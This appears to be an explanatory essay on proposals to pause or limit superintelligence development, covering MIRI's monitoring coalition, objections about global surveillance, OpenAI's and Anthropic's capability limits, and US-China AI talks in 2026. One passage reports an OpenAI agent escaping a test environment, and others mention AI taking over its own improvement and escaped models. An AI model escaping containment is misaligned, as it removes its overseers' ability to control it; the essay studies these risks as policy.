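A new coalition would face its largest monitoring costs when it had the fewest members to share them. If watching one outside country cost a hypothetical $50 million a year and members split the bill equally, a coalition of five out of 195 countries would have to watch 190 outsiders, and each member would pay $1.9 billion a year. With 100 members, only 95 outsiders would remain, and each member would pay $47.5 million, a fortieth as much.

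MIRI recognises that this would discourage small countries from joining early, and expects the United States, China and other large economies to pay at first. It lists other risks too. A member could secretly move its research to an unmonitored country. Companies in outside states could undercut firms that bore the cost of complying, and those firms would then lobby their own governments to leave the agreement. A member might also leave if it suspected that an outsider was close to superintelligence and doubted that anyone could stop it, and then try to build it first.

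Members that left would be particularly dangerous because they would have far more chips than most outsiders. Under the draft, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large computing sites, and the coalition could act against it later if it raced for superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to submit to that after deciding to leave.

Belrose's more basic objection is that even if governments could establish a worldwide pause, the institutions needed to enforce it might become a permanent global tyranny, which Belrose regards as an existential risk in its own right. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold that control.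 They also propose to limit the authorities' remit, share control between countries and make the system transparent.

The reply is reasonable if superintelligence is near and those who build it can control it. It is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because they would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The surveillance would also have to expand, judging by Scher and colleagues' own figures. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, one H100 would be as useful after about two and a half years as 16 had been at the start, and inspectors would have to account for every H100 to prevent the same training.

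Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They propose stopping the research that improves algorithms. The coalition could then leave small computers alone, but it would have to restrict what scientists study and publish. The less a government restricts research, the more it has to control computers, and vice versa. Belrose's worry becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts, and MIRI wants one that could last for decades.

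### Limits proposed in 2026

In late 2026, few people with power over AI were proposing a halt of that kind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants American legislation that would slow development without stopping it, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under his proposal, the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety but keep its export controls.

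Slowing AI development would give developers less reason to leave than banning it would, because moving to a haven would save them only the months they would otherwise lose.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. After one of its agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, which it says put it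 at a competitive disadvantage. It wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

Limits that rise over time could make havens less attractive to investors. A new data centre takes years to build, and by the time it opened, the home state might allow the work the centre was built for, leaving investors with a site in a less convenient country. This would work only if investors believed the limits would rise. If they expected a limit to stay in place for decades, they would treat it as a ban.

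A week earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories measure progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Better algorithms gradually undermine MIRI's limit on training operations, but not a limit on a model's measured ability. However, a regulator can locate a large data centre before training starts, whereas a developer learns a model's perplexity only once training is under way. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

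OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a penalty, a developer that rejected the limit would not need a haven. Laboratories could agree to stop serving or funding any of them that broke it, but they could not withhold chips from a newcomer in Patagonia or arrest its staff. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI seems to accept that states must be involved, since Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international standards.

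People also disagree about who should set such standards. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and then approach authoritarian governments. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants a UN process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks have a central role in setting the standards. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Wider membership would leave fewer possible havens outside the rules, but would give more governments a chance to delay or weaken them.

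### The talks between the United States and China

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. The incident channel would help if a model escaped or an attack looked deliberate, but it doesn't require either country to limit training, admit inspectors or refuse chips to anyone else.

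Some policy groups wanted the governments to go further. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, expected no treaty but urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify an agreement. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

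Verification would take time to prepare even if both leaders wanted a limit. Each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to data centres, because the technology for checking them remotely is immature. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms-control agreements have often done. The incident channel could count as such a first step.

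Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.
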